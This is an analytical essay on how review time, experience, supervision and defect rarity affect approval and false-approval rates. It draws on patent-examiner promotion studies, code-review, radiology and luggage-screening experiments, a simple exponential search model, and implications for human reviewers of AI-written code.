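Frakes and Wasserman have also projected that if examiners had twice as long, the overall grant rate would drop by 19 percentage points and the office would issue 80,000 fewer patents a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). That is a proportional decrease of 27%. The legal scholar Mark Lemley had assumed 10% when he argued in 2001 that more thorough examination wasn't worth its cost. The larger estimate is one reason Frakes and Wasserman (2019) reached the opposite conclusion.

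The percentage rule gives a similar estimate, with approval falling about 20 points when review time doubles. Controlling for experience reduces that estimate to about 11 points, so the 19-point projection is near the top of the range the promotion data support.

For the most senior examiners, who are at GS-14 and handle about 59% of applications, the projection is only slightly outside the observed range. Doubling the time would take a GS-14 examiner of AI applications from 23.4 hours to 46.8, just above the GS-7 allotment of 45.1. But the decisions observed at around 45 hours were made by people new to the job, and an experienced examiner might use the time differently. A GS-7 examiner would go from 45.1 hours to 90.2, far more than any examiner in the table has.

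Extra hours probably also become less useful at some point. An examiner who has already found the document that defeats a claim gains little from another day of searching, and some documents won't turn up however long she looks. Frakes and Wasserman's projection requires only that examiners find more of the best earlier work with more time. Gene Quinn, the patent attorney who founded IPWatchdog, overstated this when he objected that they assume examiners can and will find it, but he is right that a search can fail for reasons other than time.

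Doubling the time per application would also change the workforce. To decide as many applications as before, the office would need roughly twice the examining hours, and many of its examiners would be new. The promotion data can't show how an office with so many recruits would decide applications.

Even if the projection of 80,000 fewer patents is correct, some of those patents might have been valid. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledged this, writing that "we would hope that the affected patents would indeed be invalid patents".

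### Hours allotted and hours worked

The main measurement problem in all these studies is that they observe the hours the office allots, not the hours an examiner works on each application.

The patent office's productivity measure shows how an examiner's allotted time can differ from the time she spends. It divides the hours of credit she earns by the hours she spends examining. In a USPTO example, an examiner earns 72.7 hours of credit in 69 hours of examining, so she is at 105% of expectations and has used, on average, about 95% of her allotted time. An examiner at 95% of expectations has used about 105% of her allotted time. Neither percentage measures how an examiner divided her time between simple and difficult applications.

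Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that examiners may shift time between secondary and active-ingredient patent applications, which could blur their comparison of the two. A quarterly quota also lets examiners make up for two weeks of low output.

Unpaid overtime could change the estimates considerably. If examiners made up half of every cut by working unpaid, the 3-point rise in grants would correspond to about 6 points for each 10% cut in actual time. Making this correction requires knowing how much overtime examiners worked at each grade. The same caution applies to using the patent figures to predict the effect of cutting the time programmers spend on a pull request.

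### Have examiners' hours changed since?

Patent examiners' time budgets have changed in both directions. USPTO told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the examiners with the least time per application began to receive more in October 2019, and that it planned further increases for October 2020. It later tied examination times to a newer system for classifying inventions. Examiners also got more time for applications with particular features, such as more than 20 claims, according to Managing IP's *USPTO patent boss lays out big changes to exam times and routing*.

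The office planned to combine the 2020 increases with a system that matches each application to the best-suited examiner. This matching undermines the random assignment that the promotion studies rely on. If senior examiners receive different applications from junior ones, a difference in their grant rates may be due to the applications.

In October 2025 the office raised the minimum share of the production goal that examiners must meet from 95% to 100%, without changing the hours per application (Datta and Shinbashi, 2026, *What the Fiscal Year 2026 (FY26) Examiner Performance Appraisal Plan (PAP) Means*). An examiner who had been working at the old minimum therefore has 5% less time for each application. Under the percentage rule, her grant rate would rise by about 1.5 points, or 0.8 with experience controls. The change would not directly affect examiners who already exceeded 100%, although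 Fox Rothschild's *USPTO implements change to restrict examiner interviews* reports that the office also raised the targets for maximum pay.

Some examiners expect quality to slip under the new goals, according to *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025). This is a prediction, not a measured effect on grants. The Government Accountability Office raised a similar concern in *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality* (November 2026). The USPTO had 838,000 applications waiting in January 2025. Its recent progress on this backlog has increased workloads, which may have led more examiners to leave, according to MLex's *GAO says USPTO backlog reduction efforts threaten quality, examiner retention*.

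The effect of the 2025 change on grants will be hard to isolate. Like the 2010 reform, it applied across the office at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The office also restricted examiners' interviews with applicants under the same plan, and interviews can affect whether an application succeeds. A better test would compare examiners who were just above the old 95% minimum with similar colleagues already above 100%, since only the first group had to speed up.

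### Faster checking of code and medical scans

Outside patent offices, researchers have studied much faster reviewers and directly counted the defects they missed. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The programmers used a method that required them to review their own work and log their time and the defects they found. Those who read more lines per hour found a smaller share of the defects, even after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or slower, code reviews caught more than half of the defects.

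This suggests that even unhurried reviewers miss a great deal. But it doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the programmers chose their own pace, and some may have read quickly because they expected to find nothing. The programmers also already knew the code, unlike a colleague seeing it for the first time in a pull request.

One experiment avoided the first problem by setting the pace at which radiologists worked. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*, had five radiologists read abdominal and pelvic CT scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

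Halving the time added 17 percentage points to the rate of major misses. Under the percentage rule, halving the time for patents would add between 11 and 20 points to the grant rate. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since one figure is for serious errors and the other is for all approvals. The 17-point increase is also very uncertain because it comes from only five radiologists and 120 readings. But the radiologists were experienced doctors doing familiar work, and they missed more when they had to read faster. They were not promoted or supervised differently between the two conditions, so neither change could have affected the comparison.

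## Is the cause less time, more experience or lighter supervision?

A promoted patent examiner gets fewer hours per application, but she has usually also spent another year or more in the job, and the last two promotions let her sign some or all of her own decisions. Any of these changes could lead her to grant more patents. Studies that follow the same examiners over time suggest that experience raises grant rates only in the first few years. Lighter supervision is harder to rule out and may well explain part of the rise at the highest grades.

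### Comparing new examiners with experienced ones

In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (2012), Lemley and Sampat compared examiners by years of service. They followed 9,960 applications from January 2001 until June 2008, by which time all but about 1% had succeeded or failed. Within an art unit, examiners with two to four years' experience had a grant rate 5.7 percentage points higher than those with less than two years. The difference was 11.0 points for examiners with five to seven years' experience and 11.2 points for those with eight or more.

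The experienced examiners also seemed to do less work. Those with eight or more years' experience found about 1.7 fewer earlier patents for each patent they granted, compared with an average of 5.75. The patents they granted were also 13 percentage points more likely to have passed without a rejection. Lemley and Sampat took this as evidence that experienced examiners weren't simply better at negotiating, because an application that passes at the first decision seems to involve hardly any negotiation.

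Applicants had also sought European patents on 2,761 of these inventions. US examiners at every level of experience granted about 90% of the applications that the European Patent Office granted. Newcomers granted roughly 54% of those it rejected. Compared with newcomers, the rate was 17 percentage points higher for examiners with five to seven years' experience and 12 points higher for those with eight or more. If the European decisions are a fair guide, experienced examiners had a higher false approval rate and accepted hardly any more of the sound applications, although the newcomers' rate of about 90% left little room for an increase. Lemley and Sampat were reluctant to treat the European office as a gold standard because it too faces complaints about lax examination.

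An examiner with eight years' service had more experience than a newcomer, but she usually also had a higher grade, and so fewer hours per application. She had also stayed while some of her colleagues left. If the stricter examiners leave, the average grant rate can rise even if nobody becomes more generous. For example, if five of ten recruits grant 60% of their applications and the other five grant 80%, the average is 70%. If four of the stricter examiners leave, the average among the remaining six is 77%.

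Lemley and Sampat found little sign that strict examiners were more likely to leave. Examiners who left by the end of 2006 had almost the same grant rate as colleagues with similar experience who stayed. But the data excluded any strict examiners who had left before 2001. Lemley and Sampat also had no record of examiners' grades, so they couldn't separate the effect of years of service from the effect of the hours each grade allows. They acknowledged that the quota, lighter supervision or outdated technical knowledge could explain their results.

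### Following the same examiner

The promotion study compares each examiner with herself over time, which avoids the problem that examiners who stay may differ from those who leave. Frakes and Wasserman found the same steady rise in grant rates with experience as the earlier study when they, too, compared different examiners. But when they followed the same examiners and held grade constant, the grant rate rose and then fell with experience.

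| Years of experience | Grant rate relative to the first two years (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | +7.6 |
| 4–5 | +8.1 |
| 6–7 | +7.3 |
| 8–9 | +5.7 |
| 10–11 | +4.5 |
| 12–13 | +2.7 |
| 14 or more | +0.1 |

In both studies, examiners grant more after their first two years, but the findings differ on what happens later. On these figures, long service alone doesn't raise an examiner's grant rate. The high grant rates of the veterans in the 2001 sample probably had more to do with their grade, or with which examiners had stayed in the job.

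Even the early rise may partly reflect time pressure. Frakes and Wasserman explain in *Patent Office Cohorts* (2016) that the patent office generally doesn't enforce the production quota in an examiner's first year but expects her to reach full production by about the end of that year. The time she can actually spend on each application may therefore fall sharply while her official allotment stays the same.

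The later decline is less certain than it looks in the table. Every examiner gains a year of experience with each calendar year, so a model that already accounts for the examiner and the year can't fully separate the effect of experience from changes across the office. Frakes and Wasserman addressed this by treating experience as constant within two-year blocks. Blocks of three or four years also produced a rise followed by a fall, but the data are better evidence for the bend in the curve than for the exact size of the drop.

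### Learning that promotions interrupt

Frakes and Wasserman also tracked examiners' grant rates during their years at each grade from GS-12 upwards. The rate jumped at each promotion, then declined if the examiner stayed at that grade long enough. The decline is easiest to see at GS-14, where examiners spend 4.5 years on average. When an examiner reached GS-14, her grant rate was about 11 points higher than when she started at GS-12. It was 2 points below that peak by her fifth or sixth year at GS-14, and about 7 points below from her ninth year onwards.

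By contrast, the share of rejections based on obviousness tended to grow while an examiner stayed at one grade, then drop when she moved up. This fits Frakes and Wasserman's suggestion that examiners learn to build better rejections with experience, but have less time to do so after a promotion. An examiner who has handled bicycle lamps for years may know where to look for an earlier patent on a lamp that dims, but have too little time to find it once she is promoted.

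Experience alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, since a gradual change in an examiner's habits wouldn't produce a jump at each promotion. Higher pay is also an unlikely cause, because examiners' grant rates fall within a grade even as their pay rises (at GS-14, from $128,941 at the fifth pay step to $147,900 at the tenth).

Much of the evidence for learning comes from examiners who rose slowly. Researchers can measure the effect of a fifth year at GS-12 only in examiners who stay that long, and most have left the grade by then. Those who remain may have struggled to qualify for promotion or chosen to delay it. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that they can't say how experience affects fast risers in their early years. The GS-14 figures are more representative because fast risers also spend years at that grade, but only about a fifth of the examiners who reach it stay for eight years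 or more.

### Does lighter supervision explain the rise?

Once an examiner has signatory authority, she may become less careful because nobody will send her work back. More experienced examiners are also much more likely to have this authority. Lemley and Sampat inferred from the names on patents that about 10% of examiners with two to four years' experience had it, compared with 91% of those with eight or more.

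Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rise at the earlier promotions, which bring no new authority. Those promotions account for most of the rise between GS-7 and GS-14, but slightly less than half of it after controlling for experience.

We can roughly estimate how much lighter supervision might explain. With experience controls, and using the hours for artificial intelligence applications, the earlier promotions add about 1.1 points for each 10% cut in time, and the last two add 3.8. If time had the same effect throughout, it would explain only about 1.6 of the 5.8 points that come with the last two promotions. The other 4 or so could come from lighter supervision, or the later cuts in time could have a larger effect. Even if supervision accounts for all of that remainder, time would still explain about 60% of the experience-adjusted rise.

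Frakes and Wasserman also point to the kinds of rejection that examiners make less often. Obviousness rejections, which take the most time, fall most consistently and by the largest amount. Rejections for lack of novelty, which also require a search, fall somewhat less. Rejections for unsuitable subject matter or lack of usefulness don't fall. Frakes and Wasserman argue that examiners who were merely shirking would have no clear reason to cut back mainly on obviousness rejections.

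This argument is not very convincing, because an examiner who wanted to avoid effort would probably also skip the most laborious work first. The pattern of rejections for inadequate description suggests that supervision matters. These rejections don't require a search for earlier work, so a shortage of search time shouldn't affect them much. The only promotion at which they fell as much as obviousness rejections was the one that brings partial signatory authority.

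Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may check a trusted examiner's work less closely long before she can sign it herself. If so, lighter supervision could contribute to the rise at every promotion. But it could explain the whole pattern only if supervisors relaxed immediately after each promotion and then slowly became stricter again, which seems unlikely.

The 2010 reform gave examiners more time without changing their signatory authority. Drug patents improved afterward, which is some evidence, though imprecise, that time matters even when supervision stays the same.

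### Fixing an application instead of rejecting it

Perhaps senior examiners approve more applications at the first decision because they have learned to fix them. Charles deGrazia, Nicholas Pairolero and Mike Teodorescu studied this possibility in *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes* (2021). An earlier version is a chapter of Wilson-deGrazia's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (2019), much of which he wrote while working at the patent office.

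The repair is called an examiner's amendment. Before issuing a first decision, the examiner contacts the applicant and proposes changes that would make the claims acceptable. If the applicant agrees, the examiner grants the patent with those changes. In one case from the thesis, a claim listed two types of surfactant, a cleaning agent, and the examiner replaced "which may include" with "selected from". This change required the product to contain one type or the other, when both had been optional, so the patent covered fewer products.

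Patent records can count an application as approved without rejection even when the examiner has narrowed its claims. This undermines the earlier argument that approvals at the first decision involve little negotiation.

The chapter covers 4.64 million first decisions between 2001 and 2017. Examiners approved 8.8% of these applications straight away (6.5% as they stood and 2.3% with an examiner's amendment). Like the promotion study, the chapter compares the same examiner's decisions at different grades. The preferred analysis covers about 678,000 new applications that examiners first decided within three years of their latest promotion. It leaves out applications that follow from an earlier US or foreign filing, because another examination may already have shaped their claims.

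The table gives the percentage-point differences from GS-9 in this analysis. The last two columns don't add up exactly to the first because the samples differ slightly.

| Grade | All first-decision approvals | Approvals with an amendment | Approvals without an amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-11 | +0.37 | +0.27 | +0.12 |
| GS-12 | +0.41 | +0.42 | +0.04 |
| GS-13 | +0.78 | +0.74 | +0.09 |
| GS-14 | +3.28 | +1.41 | +1.95 |

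Up to GS-13, approvals with an amendment account for almost all of the rise, and the small differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. Likewise, each additional year of experience raises the rate of approvals with an amendment by about 0.16 points and barely changes the rate of approvals without one.

Amendments explain much less of the difference between GS-14 and GS-9 examiners. Setting them aside shrinks it by about 40%, or about 29% in the full set of 4.64 million decisions, which includes follow-up applications. Wilson-deGrazia accepts that GS-14 examiners are more likely than junior ones to approve applications without substantive examination.

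The chapter also tests whether an amendment is a poor substitute for a rejection, using the length of the shortest independent claim (one that doesn't refer to another claim). Longer claims are usually narrower because each added condition excludes something. In a simple comparison, amendments added 15 fewer words than a single rejection. But examiners probably amend applications that already need less work. To allow for this, Wilson-deGrazia and his co-authors predicted whether an examiner would amend a given application from how often she amended others. The difference was then no longer statistically significant, and they could rule out a shortfall of more than about 7 to 10 words.

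That is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. Amendments add about 22 words on average, so a shortfall of 7 to 10 words would still be substantial. Claim length also doesn't measure validity.

The bigger limitation is that approval at the first decision differs from the overall grant rate. Examiners approve about 9% of applications at the first decision but eventually grant roughly two thirds. In the promotion study, the overall grant rate was 16.2 points higher at GS-14 than at GS-9, or 9.6 points after controlling for experience. A 3.28-point difference at the first decision could explain only a fifth to a third of that, even if all of those applications would otherwise have failed. Wilson-deGrazia acknowledges that the results may not extend to the rest of examination.

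First decisions are still worth studying because later outcomes depend partly on the applicant's persistence. Applications also take about three years on average, while an examiner can rise from GS-7 to GS-12 in just over two, so she may do most of the searching at one grade and make the final decision at another. The applications still undecided when she is promoted may also differ in quality from those she has finished. These problems affect the promotion study, which uses the examiner's grade at the final decision.

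Examiners could be learning to use amendments because they have less time. An amendment gives an examiner full credit for the application in one round, and amendments become more common at higher grades even with experience held constant. Shorter time budgets may therefore encourage this sensible shortcut as well as careless approvals.

Wilson-deGrazia concludes that the cuts in examiners' hours generally match what they learn, and that any reform should concentrate on GS-14. The remaining difference there could come from too steep a cut in hours, lighter supervision, or excessive caution among junior examiners. If junior examiners are too cautious, some of the additional approvals at GS-14 would be correct. The study doesn't determine which cause is responsible.

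### Habits from the first year

Grant rates also vary with when examiners joined the patent office. In their cohort study, Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners who joined in 1993 had a grant rate about 11 percentage points higher than those who joined in the late 2000s. The comparison controls for the year of the decision, the technology, and the examiner's experience, grade and eventual length of service.

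They trace this to the office's attitude towards granting patents at the time. In the 1990s the office described its primary mission as "to help customers get patents" and halved the unit that checked approved applications. In 2003 and 2004 it expanded second reviews of approvals and began requiring examiners to prove their competence periodically. Examiners who joined in 2003 had a grant rate about 5 percentage points lower than those who joined in 2002. The 1993 recruits also became stricter during the 2000s but still granted more than newer colleagues. In 2009 a new director told examiners that "Patent quality does not equal rejection", and recruits after that were more generous again.

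A change in training provides a more direct test. In 2006, about half of the 1,218 new examiners received up to eight months of formal training, while the others received two weeks. The first group's grant rate was later 2.3 percentage points lower. Frakes and Wasserman think examiners in the longer course absorbed more of the office's restrictive attitude, but the course may simply have taught them to find better grounds for rejection. The office assigned the longer training by technical field rather than at random, and the analysis can only partly correct for this.

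Habits linked to an examiner's hiring year help explain why two examiners with the same hours and experience reach different decisions. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the hiring year accounts for about 20% of the lasting differences between individual examiners. It can't explain why the same examiner grants patents more often after a promotion, because her hiring year never changes. It also probably explains little of the gap between new and experienced examiners in the 2001 sample, since examiners hired between 1993 and 2001 had broadly similar tendencies.

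### What might experienced reviewers of AI output do?

None of these studies involved AI output, but their explanations lead to different predictions. If time is the main influence on a programmer who has reviewed AI-written pull requests for several years, her approval rate and false approval rate should rise when her employer expects more reviews per day, and fall again if she gets the time back.

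The learning explanation predicts that a reviewer whose time budget stays the same will catch a growing share of the defects. This may be less true of AI output than of patents, because a new model may make different mistakes from the ones she has learned to spot.

If lighter supervision is the cause, a reviewer will approve more work once a colleague no longer has to confirm her decisions, even if she has as much time as before. Giving her more time would then do little good, but spot checks of her approvals might help.

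A reviewer may also learn to correct the code herself before approving it, much as experienced patent examiners do with amendments. Her approval rate would rise without more defects getting through, and a manager who looked only at that rate could mistake her skill for carelessness. Comparing the approved code with what the AI submitted would show the corrections.

The cohort study suggests that a reviewer's first months in the job have a lasting influence on how strict they are. Someone who learned to review when AI-written code needed constant correction may remain stricter than a colleague who started when most of it worked. Someone who trained under pressure to merge code quickly may remain lenient after the pressure has gone.

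## Why would a hurried reviewer approve rather than reject?

Refusing an item usually takes more work than approving it, because the reviewer has to find something wrong and explain it to whoever submitted the work. Patent examiners are legally required to grant a patent unless they can state a ground for refusal. Programmers informally expect a colleague who sends code back to say what needs changing. A reviewer who runs out of time before finding a defect can't tell the defective item from a sound one, so she approves both. Having less time can therefore lead her to approve more, even if she is as conscientious as ever.

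### A simple model of searching for defects

Suppose that each defective item has one defect, and that a reviewer who hasn't found it yet has the same chance of finding it in every minute she keeps looking. If she finds defects at a rate of k per minute, the chance that she has still missed this one after t minutes is

f = e^(−kt)

where f is the false approval rate and e is about 2.718. If she never gave up, she would need 1 ÷ k minutes on average to find a defect.

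Suppose 30 out of 100 items are defective, and a reviewer takes 10 minutes on average to find a defect (k = 0.1) and never rejects a sound item.

| Minutes per item | Defective items approved | Approval rate | Defective share of approved items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 of 30 | 74% | 5% |
| 10 | 11 of 30 | 81% | 14% |
| 5 | 18 of 30 | 88% | 21% |
| 0 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 30% |

These invented figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate any real reviewer's behaviour. As the time falls from 20 minutes to 5, the approval rate rises by only 14 percentage points while the false approval rate rises from 14% to 61%, so the overall approval rate may be a poor measure of false approvals.

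In this model, halving the review time raises the approval rate by at most a quarter of the defect rate. (Halving t turns f into √f, and √f − f is at most 0.25.) If one item in ten is defective, the rise is at most 2.5 percentage points.

The same limit makes the model an awkward fit for patents. Frakes and Wasserman found that grant rates rose by 9 to 19 percentage points as examiners' time fell by roughly half. The model could produce such a rise only if at least 36 to 76% of applications deserved refusal. That could be true, since Matcham and Schankerman estimate that more than 80% of claims are too close to earlier patents when filed. But applicants narrow their claims during examination, which the model leaves out.

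It also leaves out the time a reviewer needs to write a rejection. Naito counts judging an item and drafting a reasoned rejection as separate parts of a reviewer's load. If the reasons take three minutes to write, a reviewer with 20 minutes has only 17 left for searching, and one with 5 minutes has only 2. The approval rates in the example become 75%, 85% and 95%. With five minutes per item, about 26% of what she approves is defective, hardly better than the 30% if she approved everything.

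### From lost ships to factory inspection

The formula comes from the theory of searching for objects at sea. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains the derivation, which is based on B. O. Koopman's work. A ship wanders at random over an area A, along a track of length L, and spots everything within a strip of width W. If the track is divided into n short pieces, each has a chance of WL ÷ nA of passing over the lost object, so the chance that they all miss it is (1 − WL ÷ nA)^n. As n grows, this approaches e^(−WL/A). At a steady speed, L is proportional to time, so the chance of missing the object after time t is e^(−kt).

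Random search is wasteful because the ship crosses some water twice and some not at all. By the time it has swept an area equal to A, it has a 63% chance of finding the object. Evenly spaced parallel tracks would raise this to 100% with a perfect lookout, or to 79% under a common model of human vision. A programmer who works through a change file by file should likewise do somewhat better than the exponential formula predicts.

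Researchers on industrial inspection have long used such curves. In *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search*, Drury and Forsman (1996) treat searching as the main part of inspection whose results depend on the resources available. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* uses the chance of finding a defect by a given time to work out when an inspector should stop.

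The exponential curve also fits some real searches well. In *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance* (Lee, Man and Chan, 2019), 28 engineering students looked through an on-screen magnifier for one X among 1,500 other letters. Successful search times closely followed an exponential curve (R² = 0.946) after a delay of about 53 seconds. A reviewer who has to understand a program before she can find fault with it presumably has a similar delay. If her time budget barely covers that delay, she has almost no time left for checking.

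The students had no time limit, yet they often gave up too early. The published averages imply they missed roughly 43% of the Xs. When they gave up even though an X was there, they had searched for 287 seconds on average, compared with 393 seconds when there was none. So giving reviewers plenty of time doesn't guarantee a long search.

### Where the model breaks down

In practice, some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose half of them take 2 minutes to find on average and the other half take 18, so the overall average is still 10. Approval rates then rise from 75% at 20 minutes to 79% at 10 and 83% at 5, a much smaller increase than before. Nearly all the defects that a reviewer misses in 10 minutes are the hard ones, which only a longer search would catch, but a manager looking at the approval rates might conclude that time hardly matters.

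Easy defects may also affect how long people look for hard ones. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) found that the time people need to find targets influences how long they search when there is none. A reviewer who keeps finding obvious mistakes within a minute could come to think a minute is enough.

Extra time may not help if the reviewer looks straight at a defect and doesn't recognise it. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review of radiology research, notes that radiologists look directly at many abnormalities they never report. If a reviewer can't recognise a fifth of all defects, her false approval rate can't fall below 20%, however much time she has.

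The assumption that she never rejects sound work is also unrealistic. Hurried people make both kinds of mistake, and an increase in wrongful rejections can hide an increase in wrongful approvals.

### Less search, a lower standard or a convenient cue?

Besides cutting short her search for problems, a hurried reviewer may lower her standard for approval and accept work despite a suspicion that would once have led her to reject it. She may also approve work because it has the usual signs of quality, such as fluent prose or passing tests.

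*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found signs of all of these. The researchers asked novices to look for a gun or knife in X-ray images of bags, and randomly gave them five or ten seconds per bag. Participants uncovered each image bit by bit with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it they had searched. The analysis covered 45 people.

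Participants with five seconds missed weapons 9.4 percentage points more often and raised false alarms 4.0 points more often. Half of the bags contained a weapon, so the share of bags they passed as safe rose by only about 2.7 points.

When a bag had no weapon, hurried participants uncovered less of the image before deciding than unhurried participants did. When a bag had a weapon, they uncovered about as much of the image but moved faster, and they missed the weapon more often.

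The search model fits these results fairly well. The miss rate was about 6% when people had ten seconds and 15% when they had five. The model predicts 24% if search time is halved, but people with ten seconds seldom used them all. They took about 6.5 seconds on bags they correctly passed as safe, compared with 4.0 in the hurried group. The model predicts a miss rate of about 17% for a cut of that size, which is close to the observed 15%. One experiment can't establish the formula, but this one suggests that time spent predicts the miss rate better than time allotted.

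Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a weapon from harmless objects, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they report one. Under time pressure, sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96 and the criterion shifted towards passing the bag. However, participants knew that failing to answer in time would count as "no weapon", so part of the shift may reflect that default. One person in the hurried group never pressed the key for a safe bag and let the clock run out instead.

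Participants also used location as a cue when they had less time. Seven in ten weapons were in the same quarter of the image. People with five seconds did 4.8 points better when the weapon was there, while those with ten seconds found weapons equally well wherever they were. Time pressure did not increase the influence of an automated warning that was right 85% of the time, though Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with much tighter limits did find more reliance on such warnings.

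Reviewers of AI output can fall back on many cues. Naito notes that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to read. AI models write fluently whether or not they are right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, which they might have improved with more time, but others saw evidence of the defect and misread it. The experiment compared kinds of output rather than time budgets, so it can't show how haste would change these mistakes.

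Experiments could test whether hurried reviewers of AI output search less, lower their standard, or rely on polish. Records of which files a reviewer opened, and for how long, would show whether she searched less. To test her standard without requiring a search, researchers could point to the faulty line and ask whether she would reject the change. If hurried reviewers still rejected less often, their standard must have dropped. To test the effect of polish, researchers could put the same defect into a polished and a clumsy version of the same work. If the polished version had a larger advantage when time was short, reviewers would be relying on polish. All of these tests also need some items without defects, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to be excellent at finding them.

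### When refusing is easier

Haste can also lead to more rejections. Suppose a reviewer approves only items she has confirmed are sound, and confirming a sound item takes 10 minutes on average. The same formula then gives her chance of confirming a sound item in the time she has. If 70 of every hundred items are again sound and she never confirms a defective one, her approval rate falls from 61% with 20 minutes per item to 44% with 10 and 28% with 5.

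Health insurance provides a real case of very quick refusals. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. Cigna's system let them reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

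Denying claims this way may also save Cigna millions of dollars a year when members don't appeal, Becker's reported in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. Two members sued, arguing that California's rules require a thorough, fair and objective review, according to The Hospitalist. Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding.

The Cigna documents show how quickly doctors can refuse claims when nobody has to write a reason for each one, but not that the doctors denied more claims because they had less time. Also, most reviewers don't work for an organisation that saves money on each refusal.

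Overloaded institutions sometimes use rules to turn work away before anyone judges its content. Naito describes how arXiv, an online repository of research papers, dealt with a surge of submissions that it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing. In 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review and position papers that hadn't passed peer review, and in 2026 the repository limited each person to two submissions a month. An approval rate that counts only reviewed items would miss these refusals.

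A volunteer who maintains free software can close a stranger's AI-written bug report unread, without explanation, whereas taking it seriously means reproducing the fault and perhaps writing a fix. If she is short of time, she will probably close more reports, including some that describe real faults. She would find it harder to dismiss a colleague's pull request, because the colleague will ask why.

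A hurried reviewer seems to choose whichever option lets her move on with the least trouble for herself, which isn't always the default. When a coding agent waits for permission to run a command, the default is closer to refusal, yet users approve nearly all of these requests. Most are probably safe, but refusing one also leaves the user with unfinished work.

### Quotas and deadlines

A quota can leave a reviewer short of time for some items even when the average budget is generous. Patent examiners have to meet theirs every two weeks, so an examiner who has fallen behind has less time for each application she finishes in the last few days.

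In the search model, this unevenness itself raises the false approval rate, even when the reviewer's total time stays the same. If she spends 10 minutes on every item, her false approval rate is 37%. If she spends 15 minutes on half of the items and 5 on the other half, it rises to 41%, because she would have caught more defects by spending the extra five minutes on the rushed items than she does by spending them on the others.

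Whether the rush leads to approvals depends on what counts towards the quota. An examiner who grants a patent in the first round gets full credit at once, which favours approval. But she earns the largest part of that credit for her first decision letter, even if it is a rejection. If she is behind on the last afternoon, she might send a cursory rejection and leave the thorough examination for the next round, so the rush would cause delay rather than unsound patents. To find out which happens, researchers could compare an examiner's decisions in the last days of each period with her other decisions, and check how the patents from each group fared at the European office. They would also need to know whether she tends to leave difficult applications until last.

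A reviewer who lets the deadline for a single decision pass approves the item if it then takes effect automatically, as in the luggage experiment, and refuses it if it lapses. A drug regulator may also be able to meet a deadline by asking the manufacturer for more evidence, which is neither approval nor final refusal.

A cluster of drug approvals just before a deadline would be hard to interpret. The regulator may have hurried the final checks. Or the drugs may have raised difficult questions that took nearly all the available time, in which case they might turn out less safe even after a careful review. Comparing them with drugs approved shortly after the deadline would be more informative than comparing them with drugs approved quickly, because the drugs approved just after the deadline would have been under review for about as long.

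### When defects are rare

Reviewers also miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this effect, by Wolfe and colleagues. When the researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%.

In this example, fewer defects still get past review when the work is better. Out of 1,000 items, people would miss 35 targets when half of the items contain one, and only 3 when one in a hundred does. But they would be a much weaker safeguard against the defects in the better work, because they would miss 30% of them rather than 7%.

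*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted considerably more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias, so the true average shift may be smaller than the published one.

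Rarity can also make people search less. *No stone unturned* notes that people spend less time examining each object when targets are rare. But giving up early can't fully explain why people miss rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, studied people who watched a changing display continuously, so they couldn't stop searching and move on. They still missed more of the rare targets.

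For this reason, extra time may do little to help. Caruso and colleagues found that the strength of the effect didn't differ significantly between experiments with short time limits and those with none, although experiments with short limits often use easier displays. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt to reduce the misses in seven ways, including making people respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

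Adding reviewers doesn't always solve the problem either. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individual students missed 51.1% of those cells, and majority votes among seven students missed slightly more. A majority is more reliable than one person only if each voter is right more than half of the time, and here the rarity of cancerous cells had pushed most students towards the same mistake.

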